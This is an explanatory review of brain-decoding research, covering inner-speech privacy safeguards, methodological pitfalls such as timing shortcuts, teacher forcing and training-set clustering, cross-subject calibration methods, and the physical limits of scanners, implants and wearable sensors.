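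The type of thinking is easier to decode than its content. Nawa and Ando (2014), in *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, scanned 11 people while they counted down or recalled events from their lives at their own pace. A classifier distinguished the two activities from a single fMRI scan with an average accuracy of up to 82%, but it did not identify which event a person was remembering.

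Dreams also arise without instruction, but the dreamer can describe them after waking. In a 2013 study, Horikawa and colleagues used EEG to detect when people in an fMRI scanner were falling asleep, woke them and asked what they had seen. They repeated this until each person had given at least 200 reports of visual experiences.

*Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* explains how the researchers turned these reports into labels. They grouped the words for objects and scenes into categories and kept those that appeared in at least ten of a person's reports, which left 26 categories for one person and 16 for another. A follow-up study applied decoders trained on waking perception to the same recordings. Zhang and colleagues cite both studies as successful decoding of dream content, but the output was about categories of objects, not a film or a story.

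The labels can be no more accurate than the person's memory on waking. The recordings also came from the start of sleep, whereas vivid dreams are typical of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. *Increased intra-thalamic and thalamo-cortical functional connections during human REM sleep* explains why researchers rarely scan people in this stage. It usually begins about 90 minutes after a person falls asleep, and the person has to stay asleep and keep still in a noisy scanner. Horikawa suggests that mind captioning could eventually describe dreams, because it can sometimes work from a single recall, but the 2025 study did not test it on dreams.

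### Keeping inner speech private

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to stop an implant from decoding inner speech by mistake. The first, for people who use attempted speech, was to train a decoder on both attempted and inner speech but label all inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, this decoder decoded inner speech much less often than one trained only on attempted speech, and it decoded attempted speech about as well. The team has not yet tested this method in real time.

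The second is for people who use inner speech to communicate. The decoder stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. The team chose "chittychittybangbang" because people rarely think it by accident. The Stanford participant tested this in real time with 80 sentences, half preceded by the keyword, and the system responded correctly in 79 cases.

This result is promising, but the test conditions differed from everyday use. The language model gave each sentence a 50% chance of being preceded by the keyword, which matched the test but would be far too high in normal life. The trial also used only instructed sentences, so it did not measure how often the decoder would unlock by accident during hours of free thought.

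Both safeguards are part of the decoder's software and leave the brain recording unchanged. They can prevent accidental output, but someone with access to the raw recordings could still train another decoder that lacks these safeguards.

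## How much of a decoder's output comes from the brain

A decoder can produce a fluent sentence or a sharp picture while using very little of the recording. Its language model or image generator may supply most of the content, and the test's design can reveal part of the answer. In some well-known cases, researchers replaced the brain data with noise and the score hardly changed.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use a likelihood ratio to explain how much a convincing output should count for:

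Λ = P(convincing | the recording shaped the output) / P(convincing | it did not)

Image generators draw realistic pictures from almost any input. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. A genuine reconstruction is then only 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a spurious one, so realism is almost worthless as evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Now suppose the test is to match a reconstruction to the right photograph out of 100, and genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time while spurious ones pass 1% of the time. A genuine reconstruction is then 90 times as likely to pass. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why researchers need to measure how often a decoder succeeds without the brain information.

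### Word lengths hidden in overlapping windows

The word decoder that d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2025 is a good example because many later studies adopted it. The decoder is given each word's start time and takes a three-second window of MEG from that point. A network processes all the windows in a sentence together, and for each word the decoder picks the candidate whose embedding is closest to the network's prediction. In the original study, decoding the words together was on average 50% more accurate than decoding each one alone.

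In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of Oxford showed in September 2026 that almost all of this gain can come from timing. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. In this invented example, a sensor returns one number every tenth of a second and each window contains eight numbers:

| Word | Start | Window |
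|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0 s | 4 7 1 9 3 8 2 5 |
| detective | 0.2 s | 1 9 3 8 2 5 6 0 |
| smiled | 0.7 s | 5 6 0 7 3 1 4 8 |

The run "1 9 3 8 2 5" begins at the third position in the first window and at the first position in the second. "Detective" therefore started two steps after "the", so "the" lasted about 0.2 seconds. In the same way, the run "5 6 0" shows that "detective" lasted about 0.5 seconds. You could still work out both lengths if the brain data were replaced with random numbers.

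More formally, the interval between two words is the shift d that makes their windows match:

d = argmin_ℓ Σ_n (x_i[n + ℓ] − x_{i+1}[n])²

Here x_i is the window for word i, and n is the number of samples where the windows overlap. In the LibriBrain100 recordings, neighbouring windows share 91% of their samples on average, and the interval between words correlates with word length at 0.90. A network that detects a short interval can favour "the" over longer words without using any brain activity.

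To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained the decoder on synthetic signals made of random, smoothed pulses. The signals were unrelated to the words, but the researchers cut them into windows at the true word onsets. The decoder chose among the 50 most common words, and every word counted equally, so guessing would score 2%.

| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
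| One continuous synthetic signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |
| A separate synthetic signal for each word, whole sentence together | 5.8% |

Most of the accuracy disappears when the overlap is removed, as the last row shows. The remaining 5.8% is still above chance, probably because the network has access to each word's position in the sentence. A decoder that processes one word at a time doesn't have that information, so its 9.5% should be compared with 2%. The recordings contain information about individual words, but much less than the original score suggested.

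The original decoder could still use brain activity despite the matching scores, since a network could reach 22% in more than one way, but other evidence suggests that it relies on timing. Joint decoding helped on all but two of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues tested. In those two, participants read words that each stayed on the screen for the same length of time. Jayalath and Parker Jones also rebuilt natural sentences from separate recordings of the same words, so that no windows overlapped. A joint decoder retrained on these sentences did no better than one that decoded each word alone.

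According to the Oxford researchers' acknowledgements, Stéphane d'Ascoli corresponded with them and checked a draft, but we can't infer from this whether he agrees with their conclusion. Several of the later studies that built on or evaluated the joint decoder came from the same Oxford laboratory.

The problem does not extend to every MEG decoder, and the first version of Brain2Qwerty passed the same control.

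### What the recordings contribute after the repair

The repaired decoder, SimpleB2T, processes each word separately. It can average its predictions over several recordings of the same word, and it gives an average more weight when the recordings agree. It then chooses the sentence by combining this brain evidence with a language model's predictions, weighting the two much as speech implants do.

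Jayalath and Parker Jones tested it on sentences a patient might need, such as "Can you help me?" These are the results for the main set of 100 sentences:

| Decoder | Recordings per word | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | None | 73.8% |
| Joint decoder with language model | 1 | 77.3% |
| SimpleB2T | 1 | 65.6% |
| SimpleB2T | 5 | 36.6% |
| SimpleB2T without the language model | 5 | 74.3% |

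With one recording per word, adding the brain data makes the error only eight points lower than with the language model alone. With five recordings per word, the error is 37 points lower, and the decoder gets 26% of the sentences exactly right. Neither the brain data nor the language model gets many words right alone, but they make different mistakes, so combining them works well. The joint decoder does slightly worse than the language model alone, because it uses overlapping windows and these test sentences have none.

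The test conditions are much easier than ordinary communication. The decoder is given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence, and it chooses from a vocabulary of 92 words. The listener also never heard the test sentences, which the researchers assembled from recordings of single words in audiobooks, podcasts and other speech. A person using such a system would have to produce each word five times to provide comparable data.

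The language model also received a prompt saying that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. The error rate was 36.6% with this prompt and 55.2% with one that gave no context. GPT-6 Astra helped write the test sentences, so they may be easier for another language model to predict than real patients' requests. The result is still an advance for non-invasive decoding, because the language model cannot account for most of the improvement from extra recordings.

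### EEG-to-text models that work equally well on noise

Some EEG-to-text models had an even simpler problem. These models generate a sentence one word at a time, and each prediction depends on the words before it. In normal use, those earlier words are the model's own guesses. But several studies tested their models with teacher forcing, which replaces the guesses with the correct words. The two procedures differ in what the model receives at step t:

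- **Normal use:** P(w_t | the model's own previous words, EEG)
- **Teacher forcing:** P(w_t | the true previous words, EEG)

Suppose the true sentence is "The film was surprisingly good". Under teacher forcing, a model that guessed "cat" for the second word still receives "The film was surprisingly" before it predicts the last word. A language model could guess "good" from these words without any EEG data.

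In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used model design, using EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained models on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each model on both. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which measure word overlap.

| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
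| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the model's score, but replacing the EEG with noise made no meaningful difference. Without teacher forcing, the model's output was often unrelated to the sentence's topic. For a lukewarm film review, it produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

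Jo and colleagues also tried other language models. The best evidence of any brain contribution came from T5, which scored 16.6 on EEG and 15.4 on noise without teacher forcing. But a version trained only on noise also scored 0.4 points higher on EEG than on noise, so much of the 1.2-point difference could be chance.

Researchers in this area have partly accepted the criticism. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), the developers of DeWave, a 2023 model, disclosed that they used teacher forcing to stop early errors from affecting later words. Later researchers also acknowledged that their gains depended on teacher forcing. Yiqun Duan, who led the DeWave study, co-authored Jo and colleagues' critique.

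Teacher forcing can be a legitimate way to test individual word predictions, but only if a model given noise is also tested with it. These results show that the tested models did not learn to use information about language from EEG, though EEG may still contain such information.

### Pictures that closely resemble the training set

Image decoders can do well by recognising a familiar kind of scene and letting the generator fill in the rest. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that this explains much of the apparent success of two influential decoders, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser, both tested on the Natural Scenes Dataset.

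Grouping the photographs in that dataset by the CLIP embeddings of their captions gives only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. The same clusters appear in the training and test sets, and many test photographs closely match training photographs, even in layout. A decoder can therefore score well on a test photograph of tennis just by classifying its subject as tennis.

To test this, the researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training data. When the decoder had never trained on skiing, for example, its predictions for skiing photographs moved towards other clusters. Its accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A control decoder trained on equally little data from all the clusters did far better.

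Ridge regression helps explain the failure. With the notation used for fitting a decoder, the predicted embedding for a new recording x is

ŷ = x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY = Σ_i m_i y_i

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training embeddings y_i, with weights m_i that depend on the recording. If the training pictures form a few tight clusters, the predictions tend to stay near them. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse, and argue that it can happen in more flexible networks too. In their simulations, adding new clusters helped, but adding more examples of the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the embedding, so the training set may not need to cover every possible kind of picture.

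The two decoders also did poorly on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from training. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic but incorrect scenes. Deeprecon has about 8,000 recordings per person, compared with 30,000 in the other dataset, which could explain some of the decline. But iCNN, an older decoder, gave faithful results on both datasets. iCNN and the critique come from the same Kyoto laboratory, so the researchers had a stake in the comparison.

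### Choosing the best picture

Selection can make weak results look strong. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to the original. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data and followed the same procedure, they still obtained some convincing pictures. If each attempt landed at random on one of 40 equally common kinds of scene, the chance of at least one match in five would be

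1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 12%

In a test set of 1,000 photographs, that would give about 120 matches to choose from when making a figure. Brain-Diffuser did not select its images this way, and a follow-up report used a fairer rule, showing three images picked at random from five.

Zhang and colleagues report that Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder scored 49.6% on NSD-Imagery, a stricter test that controls for realism, when the volunteers had seen the pictures. Chance was 50%. The test used only 12 such pictures, but other decoders did far better on them, so the test can detect genuine information.

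The choice of score can cause similar problems. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reports a reanalysis of a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. The reanalysis rebuilt imagined pictures using only CLIP features decoded from the brain. The results looked very different from the targets and scored close to the 50% chance level on two-way comparisons that used pixels, but they scored about 75% when the comparisons used CLIP. The method had adjusted each picture to match the decoded CLIP features, so a CLIP score partly measured whether that adjustment had worked.

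The original authors have since emphasised in Japanese articles that their Bayesian sampling step was novel. The reanalysis found that this step made almost no difference to the pictures. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who co-authored the reanalysis, acknowledge that it was still under review in July 2026 and that its authors are not neutral.

### How far the criticism applies to newer image decoders

Two-way scores are especially vulnerable to clusters. Suppose a test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category perfectly but nothing else. It wins every comparison with a picture from another category and half of those with a picture from the same one:

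Accuracy = (1 − 1/k) + 0.5/k

This gives 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and 98.8% for 40. Brain-IT's two-way CLIP score of 96.4% is below the figure for 40 categories, so that score alone cannot show that Brain-IT recovers more than the kind of scene.

Brain-IT's retrieval score is better evidence. If 1,000 photographs fell evenly into 40 categories, a decoder that knew only the category would pick the right photograph 4% of the time. Brain-IT reached 39.3% for the one volunteer tested, so its reconstructions must contain finer detail than the category. This does not show that it could reconstruct a kind of scene missing from its training data. Researchers would need to test that by holding out whole clusters of similar scenes from training.

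### Controls to look for

Replacing the brain recording with noise is the most direct control, but the noise has to go through the whole pipeline. In the word-decoding study, generating separate noise for each window gave a score of 5.8%, which would have made the original 22.3% look genuine. The shortcut appeared only when the researchers generated one continuous noise signal and then cut it into windows. The decoder given noise also needs the same training, hints and selection of best outputs as the real one.

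Shuffled recordings keep the natural structure of brain data but pair each recording with the wrong content. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of how much the score depends on the right pairing:

(score with right recording − score with wrong recording) / (score with right recording − chance)

Suppose a decoder scores 90% on two-way comparisons, where chance is 50%. Its score falls to 50% when it is given recordings of unrelated photographs, but only to 85% with recordings of other photographs from the same category. The measure divides the drop in score by the original score's margin above chance. It is 100% in the first case (40/40) and 12.5% in the second (5/40), so most of the decoder's success comes from recognising the category. Researchers have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

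A prior-only baseline measures how well a decoder can guess without a recording. It should use the best guessing method available, because a system given misleading data can do worse than one given no data. SimpleB2T had an error rate of 97.1% with noise and 88.3% with shuffled predictions, but the language model alone had an error rate of only 73.8%. Comparing the real result only with the noise result would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much the brain data added.

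Researchers also need to split the data by stimulus before they process the recordings, so that similar pictures or sentences don't appear in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues describe an EEG study that cut each period of imagery into segments before splitting the data, so segments from the same period could end up in both sets. The image generator can cause a less obvious leak. The Natural Scenes Dataset uses public COCO photographs, and Shirakawa and colleagues warn that the generator or CLIP may already have been trained on them.

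Many papers leave out some of these checks. Zhang and colleagues applied a list of ten reporting items to ten studies of imagined pictures, and none reported all ten in a form readers could fully check. Yang and colleagues treat a missing control as an unknown, which is reasonable because omitting a control does not make a result false.

Finally, researchers can split the data by person and test the decoder on people left out of training. This rules out reliance on some quirks of individual brains and recording sessions, but not on shortcuts in the stimuli. The joint word decoder trained on synthetic signals also worked for the 32 other people in LibriBrain100, even with speech it had not trained on. It transferred because it had learned the timing of English words, which does not depend on who is being recorded.

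## Fitting a decoder to a new person

A decoder that uses brain activity, unlike one that relies on word timing, is hard to transfer to a new person because its weights are fitted to one person's voxels. Researchers have cut the scanning time a new person needs from dozens of hours to about one, and some decoders now work without any scans of that person recorded with known content. Accuracy falls as the new person provides less data.

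### Why one person's decoder fails on another

Brains differ in size and folding, so the same region contains a different number of voxels in each person. The visual areas that MindEye2 uses contain 13,000 to 18,000 voxels, depending on the volunteer. Anatomical alignment can partly correct for these differences by warping each brain onto a standard template, so that a given position falls in roughly the same area for everyone.

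The template doesn't match the fine pattern of responses across people. A patch of cortex that responds mostly to faces in one person may lie a few millimetres away in another. In *The Pictorial Cortex*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two people's responses to the same photographs on a standard map of the cortex and found that one person's responses to different photographs were more alike than two people's responses to the same photograph. Blood vessels and baseline activity also vary between people, and even one person's response to a repeated picture changes with attention and measurement noise.

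In *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026), researchers applied a fitted MindEye2 model to new volunteers, using only anatomical alignment. It picked the right photograph about 3% of the time, apparently from 300 candidates. This is ten times chance, but MindEye2 scores 98% when it has a full set of scans from the person.

Functional alignment matches brains by how they respond instead of where each voxel lies. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, trace the approach to hyperalignment, a 2011 method that transforms different people's responses into a common space. In a simple version, two people watch the same film, and researchers look for a table of weights C such that

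X_ref ≈ X_new C

Each row of X_new holds the new person's voxel values at one moment in the film, and the matching row of X_ref holds the reference person's values at the same moment. C contains the weights for calculating each reference voxel's value from the new person's voxel values. Once researchers have C, they can convert any later recording from the new person and feed it to the reference person's decoder.

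### A shared space and one hour of scans

The most accurate decoders still use a full set of training scans, which means 30 to 40 hours per person for photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, reduced this to one hour by training a single network on seven of the volunteers and then adapting it to the eighth. Each person has a separate linear map, followed by layers that everyone shares:

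ŷ = g(x_s W_s)

Here x_s is a recording from person s, W_s converts that person's voxels into 4,096 numbers, and g is the shared network that predicts the picture's embedding. Training adjusts the maps W_s and the network g together. Each person's output only has to match the embedding of the picture that person saw, so this method, unlike the film method, works when people see different pictures. That suits the Natural Scenes Dataset, where 90% of the pictures each volunteer saw were unique to that volunteer.

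To add a new person, the team fits a new map and fine-tunes the network on the 750 recordings from that person's first session. With 15,000 voxels, the map alone has about 61 million weights, far more than 750 recordings can determine. A penalty on large weights helps, and so does the shared network, which has already learned how responses relate to pictures. Without the other volunteers' data, training on 10 or 30 minutes of scans was unstable and may have produced similar nonsense whatever the input. The other volunteers' data helped less as the new person provided more of their own.

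With one hour of scans, MindEye2 picked the right photograph from 300 candidates 57.4% of the time, compared with 98.3% with the full set of scans. Earlier versions of the paper gave the one-hour figure as 79.0%, which is the score for the reverse task of picking the right scan for a given photograph. Scotti and colleagues have since corrected the swapped labels.

Newer methods get more from the same hour. Brain-IT produces better one-hour reconstructions, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StableMind*, report retrieval scores above 81% in both directions. They blame part of the earlier error on the new person's map overfitting, and they steady it by blending its output with the average output of the maps from previous people:

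R = (1 − α)R_new + αR_others

The weight α sets how much the other people's maps contribute. Those maps take a different number of voxels as input, so the team cuts or pads the new person's list to fit, and its voxels no longer correspond with those in the other maps. The blend therefore probably helps by reducing how much the new map fits noise rather than by transferring knowledge about particular voxels.

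### Moving a language decoder with silent films

The Texas group's 2023 story decoder performed barely above chance on people it had not been fitted to. Tang and Huth got much better results with functional alignment in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024; journal version 2025). They scanned three people and treated each in turn as the new person, with the other two as references. They trained the reference decoders on ten hours of stories and aligned the brains using recordings of all three people watching the same 70 minutes of silent films or listening to the same stories.

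When the new person listened to an unfamiliar story, the converter predicted how each reference brain would have responded. The reference decoders then searched for words that fitted the converted recordings, and the researchers combined the two sets of predictions. Researchers can use films to align a language decoder because some brain areas represent the same meaning whether a person sees an event or hears about it.

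Tang and Huth scored the decoders' output with BERTScore and reported the results in standard deviations above chance. The transferred decoder scored 8.3 after 70 minutes of films and 9.2 after 70 minutes of stories, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of data from the person. These scores measure how clearly the output beats chance, so 8.3 compared with 15.3 does not mean the transferred decoder got about half as many words right. Even the fully trained decoder recovered only the gist. But with equal amounts of data from the new person, transferring a decoder worked better than training one from scratch.

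The method could help people who cannot follow hours of stories. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) transferred decoders from three healthy people to two people with aphasia, one of whom had severe difficulty producing and understanding language. Each watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories, and the layout of concepts in undamaged cortex resembled that of the healthy group. But the conference abstract gives no scores, and the experiment did not test whether the decoder could recover something a patient wanted to say.

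### Learning from examples without retraining

MindEye2 has to be retrained for each person, which requires specialists and powerful computers. BrainCoDec, the decoder introduced in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, leaves its weights fixed and receives examples from the new person as part of its input. A language model can similarly pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. BrainCoDec works in two stages:

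ω_k = T({(y_i, β_ik)}) for each voxel k

ŷ = P({(ω_k, β_k)}) across all voxels

In the first stage, the transformer T processes one voxel at a time. It takes the embedding y_i of each example picture and the voxel's response β_ik to that picture, and outputs an estimate ω_k of what the voxel responds to. In the second stage, the transformer P combines each voxel's ω_k with its activity β_k in a new scan to predict the embedding of an unknown picture. P accepts any number of voxels in any order, so different people's brains don't need to be anatomically aligned.

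Given a new volunteer's brain responses to 200 example pictures, BrainCoDec retrieved the right photograph 22.7% of the time and had it in the top five 54.0% of the time. The volunteer saw each picture up to three times, so the 200 examples could represent 600 recordings, close to the 750 in MindEye2's one hour of scanning. The researchers also used the new person's own data to select only voxels that passed a reliability threshold. BrainCoDec therefore saves more computing than scanning, and it is less than half as accurate as MindEye2 with one hour of data.

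BrainCoDec was about as accurate with 200 pictures as with all 9,000 or so. Its accuracy rose only to 27.2% when the training data already included the person, so most of its errors must come from the method or the noise in the scans rather than from the person being new.

A much smaller correction can help with EEG. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Cross-Subject Neural—Image Retrieval via Stimulus-Anchored Latent Bias Calibration*, compare a new person's responses to a few pictures with other people's average responses to the same pictures. They estimate the average difference,

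b = (1/M) Σ_i (z_i − p_i)

where z_i is the new person's response to picture i in the decoder's internal space, p_i is the other people's average, and M is the number of pictures. They then subtract some or all of b from later responses, depending on how reliable the estimate is. In one configuration, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.187 without calibration to 0.201 with two pictures and 0.234 with 16. This measure averages one divided by the rank of the true picture, so 1 is perfect. The gain was not consistent across the six configurations tested, and the preprocessing used many more recordings from the new person than the 16 suggest.

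### Decoding without calibration

Zero-shot decoders use no scans of known content from the new person. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ZEBRA*, try to separate what a scan reveals about the picture from what it reveals about the person. The network splits its internal representation E of a scan into two parts:

E = E_shared + E_person

A classifier learns to identify the person from E_shared, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. Removing all information from E_shared would also make the classifier fail, so other training goals require the network to preserve the brain signal and match the picture's embedding. The team trained on seven volunteers from the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested on the eighth.

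PictorialCortex, the decoder from Huo and colleagues, uses data from far more people, combining four datasets with 219 participants and 816,660 pairs of scans and pictures. The team first trained a network to compress and rebuild resting scans from more than 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. A second network then splits each compressed scan into a code for the picture and a code for the remaining variation, taking the person and dataset into account. When two scans show responses to the same picture, training swaps their picture codes and requires the network to rebuild both scans correctly. The network can do this only if the picture codes contain little that is specific to the person.

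For a new person, PictorialCortex first estimates the picture code using a generic person setting. It then simulates the brain scans that people in the training data would produce for the same picture, decodes each simulated scan and averages the results.

The table compares these methods with fully calibrated decoders: MindEye2 for images (about 40 hours of scans) and the Texas decoder for language (ten hours).

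| Method | Scans of known content from the new person | Measure | Score | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 1 hour of photographs | Right photograph from 300 | 57.4% | 98.3% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour of photographs | Two-way CLIP | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| Tang and Huth | 70 minutes of silent films | Standard deviations above chance | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| BrainCoDec | 200 photographs, up to three viewings each | Right photograph from 300 | 22.7% | 98.3% |
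| ZEBRA | None | Two-way CLIP | 71.5% | 93.0% |
| PictorialCortex | None | Two-way CLIP | 77.5% | 93.0% |

PictorialCortex's score comes from volunteer 1, who is unusually easy to decode, while the other image scores are averages over four people. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with that of MindEye2 with one hour of data, which it seems almost to match. ZEBRA scored 72.3% on volunteer 1, about five points below PictorialCortex.

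Both zero-shot scores are still low, since a decoder could reach 75% just by sorting the photographs perfectly into two equally common groups. Wang and colleagues say ZEBRA is comparable to fully fitted decoders on several measures, and its structural similarity of 0.375 equals that of one such decoder. But Scotti and colleagues found that models whose output was probably nonsense also scored well on structural similarity.

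Training on more people helps a decoder work on someone new. Going from four training subjects to seven raised ZEBRA's two-way CLIP score on volunteer 1 from 63.7% to 72.3%. PictorialCortex improved most between 10 and 25 people, and the gains had become small by 150. By contrast, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) recommends collecting more data from each person instead of adding people, based on eight people with 13.5 hours each. The two findings suit different goals, because more hours from one person improve a decoder for that person, while a decoder for new people has to learn how people vary.

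### How new the new people are

Most of these tests change the person but keep the scanner, the task and the type of photograph the same. MindEye2, StableMind and ZEBRA all treat one Natural Scenes Dataset volunteer as new after training on the others. The test photographs are absent from training, but they come from the same collection, which covers a limited range of scenes.

PictorialCortex covers more kinds of recording, but its training data included other people from each test dataset, and the decoder receives a label identifying the dataset. Its two-way CLIP score was 77.0% for people watching films. It was 68.3% for BOLD5000 and 61.8% for the Natural Object Dataset, which both contain responses to pictures, as the Natural Scenes Dataset does. A result from the Natural Scenes Dataset alone can therefore give too favourable an impression.

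BrainCoDec provides a stricter test. It was trained only on the Natural Scenes Dataset, recorded with a 7-tesla scanner, and then tested on three people from BOLD5000, which used a 3-tesla scanner, larger voxels and slower picture timing. Given 20 example pictures per person, BrainCoDec picked the right photograph from a set of 20 31% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. On average, it ranked about 2.5 of the 19 wrong photographs above the right one, which is equivalent to 87% accuracy in two-way comparisons. The same calculation gives about 96% for new volunteers in the original dataset, but with ten times as many examples per person.

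This is good evidence that a decoder can carry over to another scanner, though under favourable conditions. The researchers used only pictures that people had viewed four times, averaged the responses and kept the more reliable voxels. The result also depended on the embedding, and fell to 14% with one alternative to CLIP.

Khajehnejad and colleagues went further by testing their decoder, BRAID-fMRI, on whole held-out datasets without calibration. They used eight datasets from 77 people. As they added training datasets, accuracy on the held-out one rose in all seven cases, by between 10.9% and 92.1% of its starting value. They do not report the underlying accuracies, and a rise from 1% to 1.9% would count as a 90% gain. The results therefore show that broader training helps, but not that the decoder is accurate on an unfamiliar dataset. Adding datasets also increased the number of recordings,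 so the benefit may come partly from having more data.

Combining datasets also risks putting test pictures in the training set, because laboratories often use the same public photographs. Huo and colleagues found that some pictures in BOLD5000 were also in the Natural Scenes Dataset's test set and moved them out of training. The collection used for BRAID-fMRI excludes 1,186 training pictures that were too similar to test pictures.

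### What calibration demands in practice

Calibration canP require a person to cooperate steadily for an hour. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, this meant looking at 750 photographs and answering a memory question about each. Scotti and colleagues warn that even slight head movements can prevent decoding from fMRI. Someone who is in pain, confused or unable to keep still may not be able to provide an hour of usable data, even if they want to.

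Researchers also need to know what the person perceived and when. Recording during ordinary life would provide many more hours of brain activity, but researchers could not use those hours to calibrate decoders that need known content without a record of what the person saw, heard or thought.

A new person still needs scanning after calibration. MindEye2's one-hour score uses test scans averaged over three viewings of each picture, so it would be lower for something the person saw once. Tang and Huth did use single recordings, but their decoder had many successive scans from each story. Zero-shot methods have a similar requirement. PictorialCortex rescales each voxel using the rest of the scanning session, so it needs other recordings from the new person, though it doesn't need to know what the person was viewing in them.

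How long a calibration lasts depends on the device. MindEye2 was trained on data from a volunteer's first session and tested on pictures the volunteer saw in later ones, so an fMRI calibration can remain useful across many sessions. Implant signals drift enough that the decoder needs regular recalibration, although much of it can happen in the background.

Wang and colleagues say that adapting earlier image decoders to a new person often takes more than 12 hours of computing, whereas ZEBRA needs no adaptation and takes about a second per image. The wait for the earlier decoders may matter less to a patient than the hour in the scanner, but it rules out fitting one during a single appointment.

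### Using recordings made for another purpose

Some existing recordings could replace a calibration session. The film results are the clearest example, because recordings from a vision study could be used to fit a language decoder to the person who took part. Tang and Huth warn that this obscures the link between the data people give and what others can learn from it. Decoding a story would still require a new scan of the person listening to it, and reference people who had watched the same film as that person.

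Resting scans are less useful for fitting a decoder to an individual because they have no known content to match. PictorialCortex used them only to learn general patterns of brain activity across thousands of people. A routine hospital MRI usually shows the brain's structure and not its activity over time, so it can help with anatomical but not functional alignment.

Calibration may come to depend less on recordings with known content. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe recent work on the Natural Scenes Dataset that found similar geometry in different people's brain responses and used it to align those responses without pairing recordings of the same picture. In effect, the method rotates one person's cloud of responses until it lines up with another's. The volunteers had all looked at the same kind of photographs, which makes their clouds more alike than those of people doing unrelated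 things. If the method also worked on less controlled recordings, unlabelled scans could help calibrate a decoder.

Researchers already routinely reanalyze old scans. The Natural Scenes Dataset became public before MindEye2, ZEBRA or BrainCoDec existed, and each has extracted information from it in a new way. What researchers can learn from a stored recording therefore depends partly on decoders built after the person agreed to the scan.

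## Scanners, implants and wearable sensors

A better decoder can extract more from an old recording, but only information the device picked up. An implant records neurons directly but covers a small area, while an fMRI scanner covers the whole brain but its signal lags neural activity by seconds. Some of these limits come from physics or biology and will apply to any future version of the device. Others are engineering problems that better hardware can reduce.

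### Physical limits

fMRI measures blood oxygen magnetically, near-infrared devices measure it by shining light through the scalp, and ultrasound devices detect echoes from moving blood cells. All three track blood, which takes time to respond to brain activity. According to *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, the response to a picture peaks after about four to six seconds and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade. A faster scanner would take more images of this response but would not make it arrive sooner.

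EEG, MEG and implants detect electrical activity directly, so they have no such delay. But a sensor outside the head picks up a mixture of signals from many places. The mixing is worst in EEG because the brain, skull and scalp conduct electricity very differently, which smears the voltages before they reach the electrodes. Magnetic fields pass through the same tissues almost unchanged (Qin, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *The dual future of OPM-MEG*). This helps explain why Brain2Qwerty's error rate is much lower with MEG than with EEG. However, MEG is less sensitive to currents that point straight towards the scalp.

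| Device | Spatial detail | Timing | Main physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 1.8 mm voxels | Seconds | Slow blood response |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | 2–2.6 mm voxels | Seconds | Slow blood response |
| Conventional MEG | About 3–10 mm | Milliseconds | Fields weaken with distance |
| Wearable MEG | Slightly finer than conventional MEG | Milliseconds | Fields weaken with distance |
| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Blurring by the skull |
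| Near-infrared light | About a centimetre | Seconds | Reaches only the outer cortex |
| Ultrasound | About 0.3 mm | Seconds | Skull blocks and distorts sound |
| Implant in the cortex | Neurons beside each electrode | Under a millisecond | Covers only the tissue around it |

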